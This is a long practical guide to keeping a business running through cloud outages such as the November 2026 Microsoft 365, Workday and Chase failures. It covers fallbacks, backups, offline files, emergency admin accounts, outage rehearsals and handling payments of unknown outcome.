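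| Taking next-day orders | 2 | 2 hours | Microsoft email, customers' email | Telephone and paper forms |
| Loading trucks | 2 | 8 hours | Warehouse software, order data, the trucking company's email | Printed lists and a call to the trucking company |
| Entering hours for payroll | 3 | 2 days | Workday | Supervisors note hours and enter them later |
| Monthly newsletter | 3 | 5 days | Microsoft email | None |

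The company sets the alarm's objective by working backwards from when the food starts to spoil. Suppose that is two hours after the cooling fails. The duty manager needs 45 minutes to reach the site, and moving the stock to a refrigerated truck takes an hour. That leaves 15 minutes for the alarm to reach the manager. Email was too slow for this on 12 November, and even on a normal day it works only if the manager looks at a phone.

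The wholesaler usually receives 120 orders by email on a weekday afternoon and stops taking them at 4:30 p.m. The Microsoft outage began at 11:20 a.m. If the wholesaler takes the full two hours its objective allows to switch to the telephone, it has 190 minutes left, from 1:20 p.m. until the deadline. At five minutes a call, 120 orders take 600 minutes, so four people have to answer telephones. If it switches at once, two people are just enough, provided the calls are evenly spread. The objective is realistic only if the wholesaler can find those people and has a way other than email to tell customers to ring.

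Tracing the dependencies may show that a fallback depends on the same service it is meant to replace. Suppose the wholesaler's manager expects customers to use the order form on its website when email fails. If the form sends each order to the sales desk as an email, it will fail too. The printed loading lists have a similar problem if the only printer depends on Universal Print.

The wholesaler can now compare its completed table with real outages. The Microsoft failure officially lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, though a customer's own downtime could be shorter. In *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, Redmond (2026) put his own organisation's downtime at nearly 18 hours. Both figures exceed the wholesaler's limits for its alarm, its orders and its trucks, so all three need a fallback. The Workday outage lasted 18 to 26 hours, which is within the two days allowed for payroll,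 so the wholesaler could simply have waited. If it had struck the day before payroll closed, two days would have been too long, so the objective for payroll should change with the calendar.

### Choosing another way to communicate

Every fallback in the example relies on people being able to reach one another. Heaton recommends deciding in advance how colleagues will communicate if email and Teams both fail, such as through a telephone list or a messaging group on company devices. He suggests informing clients by posting a notice on the website or calling them. Fenix24, a cybersecurity firm that Kell interviewed, can move client conversations to the messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp.

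Such apps are quick to set up, but a law firm or a bank may have to keep records of what its staff tell clients, so it should work out its record-keeping before it needs the app. Phone calls and texts reach more people. Sharma found that during the outage some Australian schools texted parents to ask them to report absences by phone, and that some government staff in Japan switched to paper and text messages.

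Staff also need to know in advance which channel is genuine. Heaton reports that Microsoft's researchers saw a large wave of fake service notices on 13 November. The emails claimed that held messages would disappear within 24 hours unless the reader clicked a link, which probably led to a site for stealing passwords. Staff who know that real outage news comes by text from a particular number are more likely to ignore such an email.

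The company should also monitor for trouble with tools that don't depend on the failed service. The Microsoft outage also affected the admin centre where customers check for faults, and security alerts may have arrived late. SC Media's *Cloud resilience model invalidated by systemic threats* (2026) had warned in July that disaster plans wrongly assume recovery tools will keep working during a provider's outage. It recommended keeping monitoring and command centres separate from the main systems.

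### Restoring access and restoring data

Backup companies took a different lesson from the outage. Watson (2026), writing for the backup company Veeam in *Microsoft 365 Outage Lessons*, says the failure left data "intact but out of reach" and refers to "two recovery clocks". One would measure the time until people could reach their data again, and the other the time until the company had recovered lost or damaged data.

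For most Microsoft customers, recovery in November meant only regaining access. After a ransomware attack, in which criminals scramble files and demand payment, the service may be running while the data is useless. Workday had to restore both access and data, because customers could not sign in and records were inconsistent.

A backup copy of a mailbox cannot send or receive email. To use it during an outage, a company would need another mail system, accounts that let staff sign in to it, and time to load the mailboxes. It would also have to change the public internet record that directs its incoming mail, then merge the two sets of mail when the main service returned. Veeam's *Microsoft 365 Backup* says that a company must restore its user identities first, or the recovered mailboxes have no users to connect to.

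Most restores also go back into Microsoft 365. If the wholesaler's 250 mailboxes held 20 gigabytes each, they would total 5 terabytes. Microsoft advertises restore speeds of more than 3 terabytes an hour for its own backup service, so restoring them might take under two hours. But on 12 November the restored mailboxes would have been behind the same frozen gateways as the originals. The service is much better suited to recovering from ransomware and accidental or malicious changes, which is what Microsoft intends it for.

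Backups held elsewhere avoid part of this problem, but restoring from them may be slow. Rubrik warns that a full restore could take a large enterprise weeks or months because of limits on how fast data can move through Microsoft's systems. StorageNewsletter adds that a company may lose its backups as well if it keeps them in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It often advises waiting out an outage, since Microsoft's own repair is almost always the fastest way to recover.

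A separate copy can still be useful if staff can search it without Microsoft, for example to look up a contract or a client's telephone number. But Ropes & Gray's lawyers needed to send messages, which a searchable archive would not have let them do.

After an attack, a backup may restore less than its buyer expects. Redmond (2026), in *Restore a Microsoft 365 Tenant After a Catastrophic Attack*, points out that vendors' recovery usually covers one or two workloads, such as email or shared files, and leaves out configuration data. A company would then get its messages back but have to rebuild its settings.

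Companies still have some checking to do once access returns. Office Watch advised customers to confirm that anything important they had sent on the Thursday or Friday had arrived. It also assured them that no email was lost, which turned out to be slightly too broad. According to Heaton, Microsoft's final report says that every queued message to a business mailbox eventually got through, but some messages to personal Microsoft mailboxes expired if the owner had not used the mailbox for more than 30 days. The senders received a delivery failure notice.

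### Does the advice stand without the products?

Many of the people urging companies to prepare have something to sell. Kerravala's example of good resilience is Zscaler, a security company that checks customers' internet traffic as it passes through Zscaler's cloud. Kerravala (2023) had already praised the company for not charging extra for an earlier resilience service. Zscaler makes the same argument in its marketing, where *Smarter cloud connectivity ensures resilience against inevitable issues* says that outages occur despite the best plans.

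Zscaler describes its Business Continuity Cloud as a set of backup systems for each customer, isolated from its main service. Lin and Kuperman (2026), in *Resilience Isn't Enough*, add that the backup systems have their own network paths, support staff and process for installing software. A separate installation process is sensible, because a standby that receives a faulty change at the same time as the main service could fail in the same way, as Microsoft's gateway servers did.

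However, the product deals mainly with the loss of Zscaler itself. That risk is real, and Dark Reading has covered outages at the company, but a customer with a perfect standby connection on 12 November would still have found Exchange Online frozen.

Veeam's interest is just as direct. Watson leads the marketing strategy for its Microsoft 365 backup, according to Veeam. On 15 October, four weeks before the outage, the company announced a new recovery product for Microsoft 365 and promised customers they could "recover with precision" (Veeam, 2026). Watson's distinction between access and data is still sound, and it weakens the case for buying a backup in response to this outage. A company may well need one to protect against ransomware and accidental deletion.

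*When the cloud goes quiet, does your business keep moving?* (Ramawoothar, 2026), also published by an IT supplier, argues that no provider can guarantee uninterrupted service. This is true regardless of the source. Merritt Maxim, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, made a similar point to Dark Reading about Zscaler's own outages. He thought companies trusted the cloud so much that they failed to assess and prepare for what could go wrong.

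Most of the wholesaler's plan requires no new product. Its managers need a few days to rank activities and trace dependencies. The fallbacks are mostly telephones, paper and a text-message setting on an alarm, and staff need to practise using them. The main exception is a company like Ropes & Gray, which probably needs to pay for a second email system because its clients expect written advice the same day. Before buying one, it can ask the vendor to show a lawyer signing in and writing to a client with every Microsoft service switched off.

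## Rehearsing an outage with offline files and emergency sign-in

A fallback that looks sound on paper can still fail at a step nobody thought about. In a briefing published on 24 November 2026 for Implicator, a technology news site, Marcus Schuler follows a job through the points where it can stop. Only the briefing's summary is public. In his example, an adviser could phone clients, the usual substitute for email, but lacked market updates, so a client who asked about the market would have learned little from the call.

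The same approach suits most office jobs. Suppose a client of a small financial advice firm wants to know by 3 p.m. whether to sell a holding. The adviser needs the client's phone number and file, a current price, a telephone and a place to record the advice. If the number is in Outlook, the file in OneDrive, the price in a daily email and the record in a shared spreadsheet, a failure like Microsoft's could leave the adviser with only a working telephone.

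Ramawoothar suspects that many organisations would learn a lot by asking whether they have ever tested working without these systems. He doesn't think they need to duplicate the systems. Sometimes another secure way to reach critical information is enough, and for the adviser that could be a copy on the laptop.

### Why a file listed on a laptop may not be there

OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, lists all of a user's files in the ordinary Windows file window, including online-only files, which aren't stored on the laptop. This default setting saves disk space. According to Microsoft's *Save disk space with OneDrive Files On-Demand for Windows*, an online-only file downloads when the user opens it and will not open without an internet connection.

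An icon beside each OneDrive file shows where it is stored. A blue cloud means the file is only online. A green tick means the laptop has a copy, usually because somebody opened the file there. A solid green circle with a white tick means the user has set OneDrive to keep the copy permanently.

Storage Sense, a Windows feature that frees disk space, can make files marked with a plain green tick online-only again after a set period. A contract that opened in a September test might no longer be stored on the device by November. Users can prevent this by right-clicking the file and choosing "Always keep on this device".

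Marking a whole folder is better because OneDrive then also downloads new files that colleagues add to it. Otherwise, files created on other computers arrive as online-only. If five colleagues contribute equally to a shared folder, about 80% of its new files are online-only at first on each person's laptop. Windows also can't search the contents of online-only files, so staff who have forgotten a document's name may not find it.

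Google's desktop program for Drive, its file storage service, has two modes. In streaming, the default, files stay online unless someone opens them or marks them as available offline. In mirroring, the computer keeps a full copy. Mirroring is safer in an outage, but according to Google's *Stream & mirror files with Drive for desktop*, shared drives can only stream. Many companies keep their common files in shared drives, so staff have to mark the important folders as available offline by hand.

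People can lose access to streamed copies by trying to fix the problem. Google warns that users cannot open them after signing out or, on many computers, after closing the program. Disconnecting the account deletes the offline files, according to Google's *Customize Drive for desktop settings*. People often sign out and back in when software stops working, so a company's outage instructions should tell staff not to do this.

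Google Docs, Sheets and Slides files need separate preparation. The user has to turn on offline access in Chrome or Edge while still connected, and can click the status icon beside a document's title to check that it is ready to use offline.

### What cached email holds

Cached email is the copy of a mailbox that an email program keeps on the computer. Classic Outlook, the long-established Windows program, keeps 12 months of messages by default, according to Microsoft's *Turn on Cached Exchange Mode*. On 12 November 2026, that copy would not have included a contract that a client emailed in September 2025 unless the user had chosen a longer period.

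The new version of Outlook may keep less mail offline. In June, Windows Latest's *Outlook offline upgrade for Windows 11* (2026) reported a 180-day limit, with one-year and two-year options planned. When the outage struck, a 180-day copy would have reached back only to mid-May. Offline access to attachments also depends on a setting called "Include file attachments", which users should check.

Even a recent message may not contain its document, because people often share files as OneDrive or SharePoint links, which can look much like attachments in the mailbox. Opening these links still requires a connection, according to Microsoft's *Outlook* (2025).

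Gmail stores email offline only after an administrator allows it and the user turns it on. By default it stores 30 days of email with attachments, and the user can choose 7 or 90 days instead. Google says the administrator's change can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone, so a company that waits until an outage begins may be too late.

| Software | What the device holds by default | What to do before an outage |
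|---|---|---|
| OneDrive | Files that the user created or opened there | Mark essential folders "Always keep on this device" |
| Google Drive | Files that the user opened recently | Mirror personal files and mark shared folders "Available offline" |
| Google Docs, Sheets and Slides | Some recent files, once offline access is on | Turn on offline access and mark essential files |
| Classic Outlook | 12 months of email | Choose a longer period if old contracts matter |
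| New Outlook | Up to 180 days of email | Check the period and the attachment setting |
| Gmail | Nothing; 30 days once offline email is on | Turn it on and consider 90 days |

Cached email is mainly useful for reading. Microsoft explains that a message written offline waits in the Outbox and is sent when the connection returns. If an adviser writes "please sell today", hears nothing and telephones the instruction instead, the email could reach the broker the next morning and look like a second order. Staff should clear outdated messages from the Outbox before they reconnect. Payments carry the same risk of duplication.

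### How edits merge after reconnection

When two people change the same Word document, one of them offline, the software tries to combine their work. In an example from the advice site SharePoint Maven, OneDrive offered to keep both versions or merge them in Word. The writer chose to merge, and both people's changes appeared in one document within about ten seconds.

The software can't resolve some conflicting edits, such as two different rewrites of one sentence. The user then has to save a separate copy or discard the changes, according to Microsoft. Saving a copy is safer for someone in a hurry, since a colleague can compare the versions later.

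When Excel cannot merge some changes, it lists them in a side panel. Clicking the X in the panel's corner discards those changes, and users may do this by accident because in most programs an X only closes the panel. Excel also keeps an unmerged copy on the computer for seven days, according to Microsoft's *How to manage merge conflicts in Excel Cloud files*, so someone who notices the loss within that time may still be able to recover the work.

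In Google Drive's streaming mode, changes that have not yet uploaded are kept in a temporary store on the computer. Google warns that these changes can disappear if the store is cleared or damaged. With mirroring, the changed files stay on the computer as ordinary files.

Software can successfully merge offline copies of a file and still leave conflicting entries. If two assistants book different clients for the same 3 p.m. appointment in separate rows of a spreadsheet, the software may keep both rows without flagging the conflict. One person should therefore be in charge of each shared list during an outage, and colleagues can phone that person with changes.

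### How to set up emergency access accounts

Local copies help a user who can get into the laptop but can't reach the cloud. An emergency access account is a spare administrator account for when normal sign-in fails, perhaps because the only administrator has left or because a phone network is down and nobody can receive a sign-in code. Tiffiany (2026), in *Don’t Get Locked Out*, recommends such accounts even for small nonprofits, because they let an organisation manage users and change security settings when its usual administrators are locked out.

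Microsoft recommends at least two of these accounts. They should exist only in Entra ID, its cloud sign-in service, so that they don't depend on a company's own sign-in servers. Each needs the Global Administrator role, which gives very wide powers over a company's Microsoft services. The role should be permanently active, because some companies otherwise require a colleague to approve its use, and that colleague may be locked out too.

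The recommended emergency sign-in method is a passkey, a digital credential that replaces the password and can be kept on a small physical security key. Organisations that already issue certificates can use one instead. Either way, the method should differ from the one administrators normally use.

On 23 February 2026, people at Missouri S&T (2026), a university, had trouble signing in to Microsoft 365 because of a fault with Duo, a Cisco product that checks users' identities. Microsoft's own services were working as expected. The university closed the incident just under three hours after it began. An emergency account that relied on Duo would probably have had the same trouble, but one with a passkey could have avoided it.

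The company must also register the passkey in advance. Microsoft (2026) reported that the website where users set up extra sign-in checks had trouble for four hours on 1 June. An administrator who had waited until that morning to register might not have been able to.

Companies often have rules that block a sign-in unless it meets certain conditions, such as coming from an approved device. Microsoft, which calls this system Conditional Access, advises excluding emergency accounts from every rule that could block or restrict them, since a rule that is sensible on a normal day may lock out the one person who can fix the problem. Rules that only report on sign-ins can still apply to these accounts.

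These exclusions make the accounts attractive to an intruder, so their credentials need physical protection. Microsoft suggests keeping them in fireproof safes in separate places that several authorised people can reach. A five-person firm could keep one key in the office safe and the other in a safe at the owner's home. Neither should depend on one employee's phone. Microsoft also calls for a designated secure computer. A very small firm could reserve a well-maintained spare laptop instead of buying one.

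Jisc, which provides technology services to British universities and colleges, advises keeping emergency accounts off email and Teams to reduce their exposure to phishing. It also suggests registering several sign-in methods for each account. This gives more protection against a lost key, provided each extra method is as strong as the first.

Every use of an emergency account should trigger an alert to another administrator. Microsoft describes how to send one by email or text message. Text is the better choice, since an emergency may well affect email. Afterwards, someone should check whether the sign-in was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and review what the person changed.

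Microsoft tells companies to test their emergency accounts at least every 90 days, and again when technical staff change. The test should include an administrative task, because an account can still sign in after losing its administrative permissions. Companies that skip the test may find in a crisis that the credentials have expired or the alerts don't work, according to Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*. Microsoft also recommends replacing the credentials every 90 days. For a small firm with physical keys, replacing them after a staff change seems more important than replacing them every 90 days, since each new registration is another chance to make a mistake.

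### Would an emergency account have helped in November?

An emergency account probably would not have helped most companies during the November outages. It still signs in through Entra ID, so it is useless if Entra ID itself is down, and it can't repair an application that only the supplier controls. On 12 November, an administrator with a working emergency account could not have restarted Microsoft's gateway servers or read the email behind them. The account would not have helped Workday's customers either, because Workday had closed its own system.

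There is no good evidence that Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, failed that day. Microsoft's final report does not list it among the affected services. The list begins with "including", so it may be incomplete, but Microsoft would probably have mentioned a general sign-in failure.

CYPHER Learning, which sells online training software, did report "sporadic slow response times and sign-in failures via Microsoft 365" at 8:06 p.m. on 12 November. The company thought the problem was related to the Microsoft outage, according to *CYPHER Learning* (2026) from Pingoru, which copies notices from suppliers' status pages. The notice, which listed the incident as minor, suggests that the disruption affected sign-in for some outside products, but not that people everywhere were locked out.

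The list of affected services includes Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices. An Intune fault could stop people from signing in, because some access rules check whether a laptop is marked as safe in Intune. If such a check failed, an administrator could use an emergency account to relax the rule for a few essential staff. Nobody has reported that such a check failed in November.

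Email can also be a hidden dependency when signing in to other services. Many websites send a code or password reset link by email, and staff who could not open their mailboxes could not have used either. International Business Times' *When the Cloud Goes Down* (2026) advises companies to look for such dependencies, such as a sign-in system in the same cloud as their email.

### A one-hour rehearsal for a five-person firm

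The hypothetical advice firm has an owner, two advisers, an office manager and an assistant. It uses Microsoft 365 for email and files, and it rehearses an outage by working through one job, advising a client before 3 p.m. The assistant does not take part, but stays connected in case a real client needs help and can stop the exercise if one does.

A few days before the test, the owner chooses a quiet hour and gives everyone a printed list of mobile numbers. The office manager creates a practice document in the shared folder and writes down two old emails to look for, one from 10 months ago and one from 14. Nobody should download anything specially for it, because the firm wants to know what the laptops hold on an ordinary day.

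The advisers disconnect their laptops from the internet for the hour. They keep their mobile phones, since mobile networks were not part of the Microsoft outage, but they can't use Microsoft apps on them. If the firm's office phones run through Teams, they can't use those either.

| Minutes | Task | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | The owner texts everyone that email, Teams and OneDrive are down. | All four colleagues reply by text or phone within five minutes. |
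| 5–15 | Each adviser opens a client's file, a current contract and a blank advice form, then adds a line to the practice document. | All three files open within two minutes each, and the contract is the latest signed version. |
| 15–25 | Each adviser looks for the two old emails and opens their attachments. | The adviser finds both, or gets the documents from another approved place. |
| 25–40 | One adviser finds a current market price and phones the other, who plays the client. The adviser records the advice on the form. | The price is less than 15 minutes old, and the form shows the time, the price and the client's decision. |
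| 40–50 | The owner signs in to an emergency account on the spare laptop, which stays online, and opens the list of users. | The sign-in works within five minutes, and the office manager's phone receives an alert before the step ends. |
| 50–60 | The advisers check their Outboxes and reconnect. The group agrees what to fix. | Both lines appear in the practice document, no outdated email goes out, and each failure has a person and a date against it. |

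Each condition needs a number or a visible result, so that the office manager can judge it without asking people how they felt it went. The limits above are only suggestions. A 15-minute-old price might be fine for a pension review but useless for trading shares.

The office manager fills in a paper record sheet during the exercise. The entries below are invented to show how a firm might use it.

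| Task | Minutes taken | Passed? | What stopped it | Who fixes it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach everyone | 4 | Yes | Nothing | |
| Open three files | 10 | No | One adviser's contract was online-only | Adviser marks the folder today |
| Find old emails | 10 | No | The 14-month-old email was not on either laptop | Office manager lengthens the period by Friday |
| Advise the client | 15 | No | The price bulletin comes only by email | Owner arranges another source this month |
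| Emergency sign-in | 6 | No | The alert went to email, not to a phone | Office manager adds text alerts by Friday |
| Reconnect | 8 | Yes | Nothing | |

In this example the firm fails four of the six tasks, which would be a useful result for a first attempt. It can fix three of the four failures by changing settings, which takes a few minutes. The price bulletin is the hardest to replace and the most important, because without it the adviser in the rehearsal is in the same position as the one in Schuler's briefing.

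The rehearsal takes about five hours of staff time. A firm this small could run it once a year and repeat only the ten-minute emergency sign-in every 90 days. It should run the whole rehearsal again after changing its email program or moving its files.

Switching off the internet does not exactly reproduce the outage of 12 November, when the internet worked but Microsoft's services were intermittent. A program might have kept trying to connect instead of switching to its local copy, and staff might have wasted time wondering whether to wait. To rehearse this, the owner could announce halfway through that email seems to be back, and then that it has failed again. An hour is also too short to reveal some problems, such as a backlog of paper forms that somebody has to type in the next day.

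Larger organisations need more than this, but the same principle applies. During the Microsoft outage, some staff in British hospitals used paper patient records, and International Business Times recommends that employees know where such materials are and practise with them. A nurse who first sees the paper form during an outage will probably be slower and make more mistakes than one who has practised with it.

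### Leaks, stale copies and personal accounts

An offline copy can leak if someone steals the laptop or an employee leaves the company with it. This is a serious objection to offline copies at a firm that holds clients' financial or medical records. Companies can reduce the risk by encrypting laptops and storing on them only what people need for a day or two of work. The advice firm may have hundreds of clients, but an adviser may need full files for only the 20 with decisions due that week, plus phone numbers for all the clients.

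Administrators can also restrict offline copies centrally. Since April they have been able to block offline attachments in the new Outlook, according to itelio's *Offline attachments policy for the new Outlook for Windows*. Google lets them force Gmail to delete its offline data when a user signs out. Both controls make leaks less likely but make it harder to work through an outage. A company could reasonably block offline attachments for most staff and allow them for the few whose work can't wait during an outage, as long as it decides this in advance and rehearses with the same settings.

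Old information is mainly a problem in copies that don't update themselves. OneDrive refreshes its local copies whenever it has a connection, so in a day-long outage they are at most about a day behind. A printed list may be a year behind, so it needs a date at the top and someone responsible for replacing it. The harm also depends on the information. Most phone numbers from last month still work, but an adviser who quotes last month's price could cost a client money.

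Staff may also ignore the approved fallback and use whatever tools they have. Sellers (2026), in *Hospitals, airlines and governments hit by Microsoft outage*, suggested that the bigger risk for insurers might be what employees did to keep working. An adviser who sends a client's file from a personal email account solves the immediate problem, but the firm has no record of the message and no control over the copy. The client may also be unable to tell the adviser from a fraudster using a new address.

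Forbidding personal accounts is unlikely to be enough when a client is waiting and nothing else works. People need an alternative that is nearly as quick and that they have used before. The rehearsal should therefore count a task as failed if someone completes it through a personal account, even if the client gets what they need. Such a failure means the firm's approved method is too slow or too hard to find.

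### Keeping a rehearsal away from live systems

A badly isolated test can cause an outage, as Workday found when its standby site connected to live databases. The small firm's exercise avoids most of this danger because it disconnects a few laptops and leaves the services alone. Its riskiest step is the emergency sign-in, since a Global Administrator can change or delete almost anything by mistake. Opening the list of users is harmless. If the firm also wants to check that the account can make changes, the owner can edit the job title of a test user.

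An email written offline during the rehearsal will go out when the laptop reconnects. Advisers should therefore address practice emails to a colleague, never to a client, and put the word "test" in the subject line.

Rehearsing a switch to standby computers is much riskier. Before the test, an engineer should try to reach the live databases from the standby site and confirm that the attempt fails. The company should also decide who can stop the test and give that person a way to disconnect the standby site that does not depend on the systems being tested.

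## Handling payments whose outcome is unknown

If the screen freezes after someone presses "send" on a payment, staff may be unable to confirm whether the money has gone. The payment's outcome is unknown until someone finds reliable evidence that the bank has paid, refused or cancelled it.

### How a payment ends up in doubt

An online payment needs at least two messages, the payer's instruction to the bank and the bank's reply, and either can get lost. The bank may also accept the instruction but leave it in a queue until its systems recover. The payer sees the same frozen screen in each case, but the right response depends on what happened.

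| What happened | If the payer sends it again | If the payer waits |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction never reached the bank | The supplier gets one payment | The supplier gets nothing and the deadline passes |
| The instruction is in the bank's queue | The supplier probably gets two payments | The supplier gets one payment, perhaps late |
| The bank paid, but its reply got lost | The supplier gets two payments | The supplier gets one payment |
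| The bank refused, but its reply got lost | The bank may refuse again | The supplier gets nothing and the deadline passes |

More confirmation messages would not remove the problem. If the payer had to acknowledge the bank's reply, that acknowledgement could get lost too, and the bank would not know whether its reply had arrived.

People can pay twice even on a normal day. In *DRN-6278482*, the Financial Ombudsman Service ruled on a complaint against Chase's British bank by Mr O, who sent a payment in the app and could not see it leave his account. Chase was still running security checks, which it finished less than five minutes after he viewed a screen confirming the payment. He sent the money again just over five minutes after the first attempt. He reported the mistake within 30 minutes, but by then it was almost midnight and Chase could not act until the next working day. The recipient's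 account no longer held enough to return the money. The ombudsman rejected his complaint because he had seen the confirmation.

Mr O took a missing debit as proof that the payment had failed. This is unsafe because a payment can go through before the app lists it. According to a March notice preserved in Pingoru's *Chase UK incident* (2026), payments were going through and balances were updating properly, but transactions were slow to appear in the app's activity list. A customer who checked only the list could have paid twice. Comparing the balance before and after the payment would probably have revealed that the money had gone.

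### What Chase customers saw on 16 November

Complaints about Chase on Downdetector began to climb at around 10 a.m., according to *It is not cyber-related* (Amure, 2026). *Days after Microsoft and the FAA went dark* (Gioino, 2026) reported more than 20,000 by 2:22 p.m., while other outlets reported a peak of nearly 5,000. The larger figure is probably a running total and the smaller one a count for a short interval.

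Some customers who opened the app saw a message that services were unavailable. Dina's *Chase blames a software bug for Monday’s US online banking outages* (2026) reports that 52% of complaints concerned balances and transactions, 21% web log-ins and 17% transfers. Many people therefore probably had trouble with the records they needed to check a payment.

Other ways of checking were unreliable too. Some customers said they could not finish transactions in branches, and bank workers on Reddit said phone systems were down, though it isn't clear that all of them worked for Chase. Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to other apps, had problems connecting to Chase accounts. A business whose accounting software gets its bank records through such a link might have been looking at old figures.

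*A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) includes statements from the other parties to these payments. Early Warning Services, the bank-owned company that runs Zelle, said its network was fully operational. Bank of America told Fortune that its systems had worked normally all day, but Downdetector had received about 2,000 complaints about the bank by 2 p.m.

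Veiga (2026) explained in *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks* that a Zelle payment between a Chase customer and someone at another bank could be late even though the other bank and Zelle were both working. A customer whose own bank is working therefore can't assume that a payment has arrived, because the recipient's bank may have a problem.

Chase, which blamed a software bug, told Gioino that some transactions were "taking longer than usual to complete" and that customers still had access to their accounts and funds. Many customers described worse problems. In that statement, its post on X and its comments to the Associated Press, the bank did not mention duplicates or advise customers on whether to resend a payment. Its wording suggests that at least some payments were waiting in a queue, in which case resending them would have risked duplicates. By evening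 Chase said transactions were "processing normally", according to *Bank outage* (Weaver, 2026). Even after the system recovers, a customer still has to check each delayed payment.

Chase said more about duplicates after a different failure in June 2023, when some customers saw rent leave their accounts twice. The bank said it had reversed the duplicates and adjusted the related fees, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Glitch at JPMorgan Chase Caused Double Online Transactions* (2023). Most of the anecdotal evidence in Digital Transactions' *A Snafu at Chase Doubles Debits for Zelle Users* suggested that recipients had received only one payment. So two debits don't prove that a supplier has been paid twice. If the payer demands a refund straight away and the bank then reverses the duplicate debit, the supplier may be left unpaid.

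Customers may have to ask for any fees back. Amure found that neither Chase nor Wells Fargo, whose customers could not log in for part of 2 December, had announced automatic refunds by 6 December. Chase charges consumers $34 per overdraft, up to three times a business day, so a payment delayed or duplicated at a bad time could cost a customer up to $102 in a day. Federal guidance tells customers to request a credit for fees that an outage caused, but banks don't have to agree. After an outage in 2010, Chase offered to refund late fees to customers who called.

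The Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes a bank liable for damages if it fails to carry out a proper transfer request on time. The bank has a defence if the customer already knew about the technical malfunction when requesting the transfer. The act covers consumer accounts, so a company generally must rely on its contract with the bank and on state commercial law. In either case, a record of what the payer sent, and when, makes the claim easier to prove.

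### Making a repeated request harmless

An idempotency key is a unique reference that lets software repeat a payment request without paying twice. An action is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once, such as pressing the call button for a lift.

The payer's software creates the key before its first attempt, saves it with the payment details and sends it with the instruction. The bank's or payment company's system looks up the key in its records. If the key is new, the system stores it and makes the payment. If the system has already completed a payment under that key, it returns the original result and moves no money. If the first request is still in progress, the system reports that and does not start another.

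Under this arrangement the software can safely retry in every row of the table above, within some limits. It must save the key before sending the payment, because if it crashes and retries with a new key, the provider will treat the retry as a new payment. The provider must record the key and the payment in a single step, or a crash between the two could allow a duplicate. Providers may also delete old keys after a set period, so a retry the next week might count as new. The key also doesn't prevent a duplicate if the company sends the payment again through a different bank.

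A small firm that pays through a bank website usually can't supply a key. The website may use one internally, but a user who fills in the form again will probably create a new payment. Typing the invoice number in the reference box helps people find the payment later, but it doesn't help the bank block a duplicate unless the bank checks for one.

### Safeguards that need no software

The firm can still ask the bank what happened to a particular payment, which is called a status enquiry. Larger companies can do this automatically through their payment software, while a small firm checks the payment list on the bank's website or telephones. "Paid", "refused" and "cancelled" are useful answers. "Not found" is much less useful during an outage because the instruction may be in a queue that the bank's staff can't see. The firm should ask whether the bank can cancel the payment so it can't go out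 later, and send a replacement only after the bank confirms the cancellation.

The firm needs a log of payments whose outcome is unknown, on paper or in a file that opens offline. Each entry gives the payee, amount, invoice number, time, sender and method, along with any evidence so far of whether the payment went through and the time of the next check. One person owns the log, and nobody resends a listed payment without that person's agreement. This prevents a common kind of duplicate payment, in which a colleague sees an invoice still marked unpaid and pays it.

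The final check is reconciliation, in which the firm compares its log with the bank's records line by line once those records are up to date. Each completed payment should match exactly one debit. A payment with no debit is still unpaid or delayed. If a payment has two debits, the firm needs to call both the bank and the payee. The firm should also look for debits that match nothing in the log, since a colleague may have paid something without recording it. Accounting software can do most of the matching, but a firm with ten payments a day can do it by hand in a few minutes.

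### A $48,000 payment with a 5 p.m. deadline

In this invented case, the food wholesaler from the earlier example owes a fish supplier $48,000 by 5 p.m. At 10:05 a.m., the bookkeeper sends the payment by wire, a same-day bank transfer that is hard to reverse. The account holds $110,000, so paying twice would leave only $14,000. The wholesaler also has $60,000 at a second bank.

| Time | What the bookkeeper finds | Decision and log entry |
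|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | The website freezes after "send" and shows no confirmation. | In doubt. Do not resend. Mark the invoice so that nobody else pays it. |
| 10:20 a.m. | The payment list has no entry, and the balance is still $110,000. | In doubt, since both may be out of date. Call the bank. |
| 10:50 a.m. | The bank's agent can't see today's wires. New wires must be in by 4 p.m. | In doubt. Make a final decision at 3:30 p.m. Call the supplier. |
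| 11:10 a.m. | The supplier has received nothing and will consider an extension. | In doubt. Check the bank again at 1 p.m. |
| 1 p.m. | The payment list shows the wire as "pending". | The bank has the instruction. Do not resend. Ask the supplier for more time. |
| 1:15 p.m. | The supplier agrees by text to wait until noon tomorrow without a fee. | Wait. Save the text. |
| 3:30 p.m. | The wire is still pending, and the bank can't promise to cancel it. | Do not pay from the second bank. |
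| 4:40 p.m. | The list shows "sent" with a tracing number. The supplier confirms receipt at 4:52 p.m. | Paid. Reconcile tomorrow. |
| 9 a.m. next day | The bank shows one $48,000 debit, and the supplier has one receipt. | Closed. |

The most dangerous moment is 10:20 a.m., when the missing entry and the unchanged balance both make it look as though the payment failed. In this example, they were just late. Calling the supplier helped more than any call to the bank, because an extension removes most of the harm from waiting. The bookkeeper should call the supplier on a number the firm already has, and be suspicious of any message that day with new account details.

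If the bank had confirmed a cancellation at 3:30 p.m., the bookkeeper could have paid from the second bank under a new log entry. The hard case is one where the bank knows nothing and the supplier refuses to wait. The wholesaler then has to compare two risks. Suppose a late payment costs a 2% fee, or $960, and there is a 5% chance that the supplier would never return a duplicate, an average loss of $2,400. If *p* is the chance that the first payment has gone or will go through, resending is cheaper only when

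(1 − *p*) × $960 > *p* × $2,400.

This holds when *p* is below about 29%, so the wholesaler should resend only if it is at least 71% sure that the first payment will never go out. If being late would stop deliveries and cost $10,000, the threshold for *p* rises to about 81%, and resending makes sense even when the first payment has probably gone through. Nobody will know *p* precisely during an outage, but the calculation shows how much the decision depends on the cost of being late, which the owner can ask about in the morning.

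### Trades agreed by phone

The outcome of a trade can also be unknown. Suppose the adviser in Schuler's briefing telephones a broker to sell 300 of a client's 500 shares, and the written confirmation is held in a queue. If the adviser assumes the order failed and places it again, the broker may try to sell 600 shares, more than the client owns. Even if the first order did fail, the price may have changed by the time the adviser places the second.

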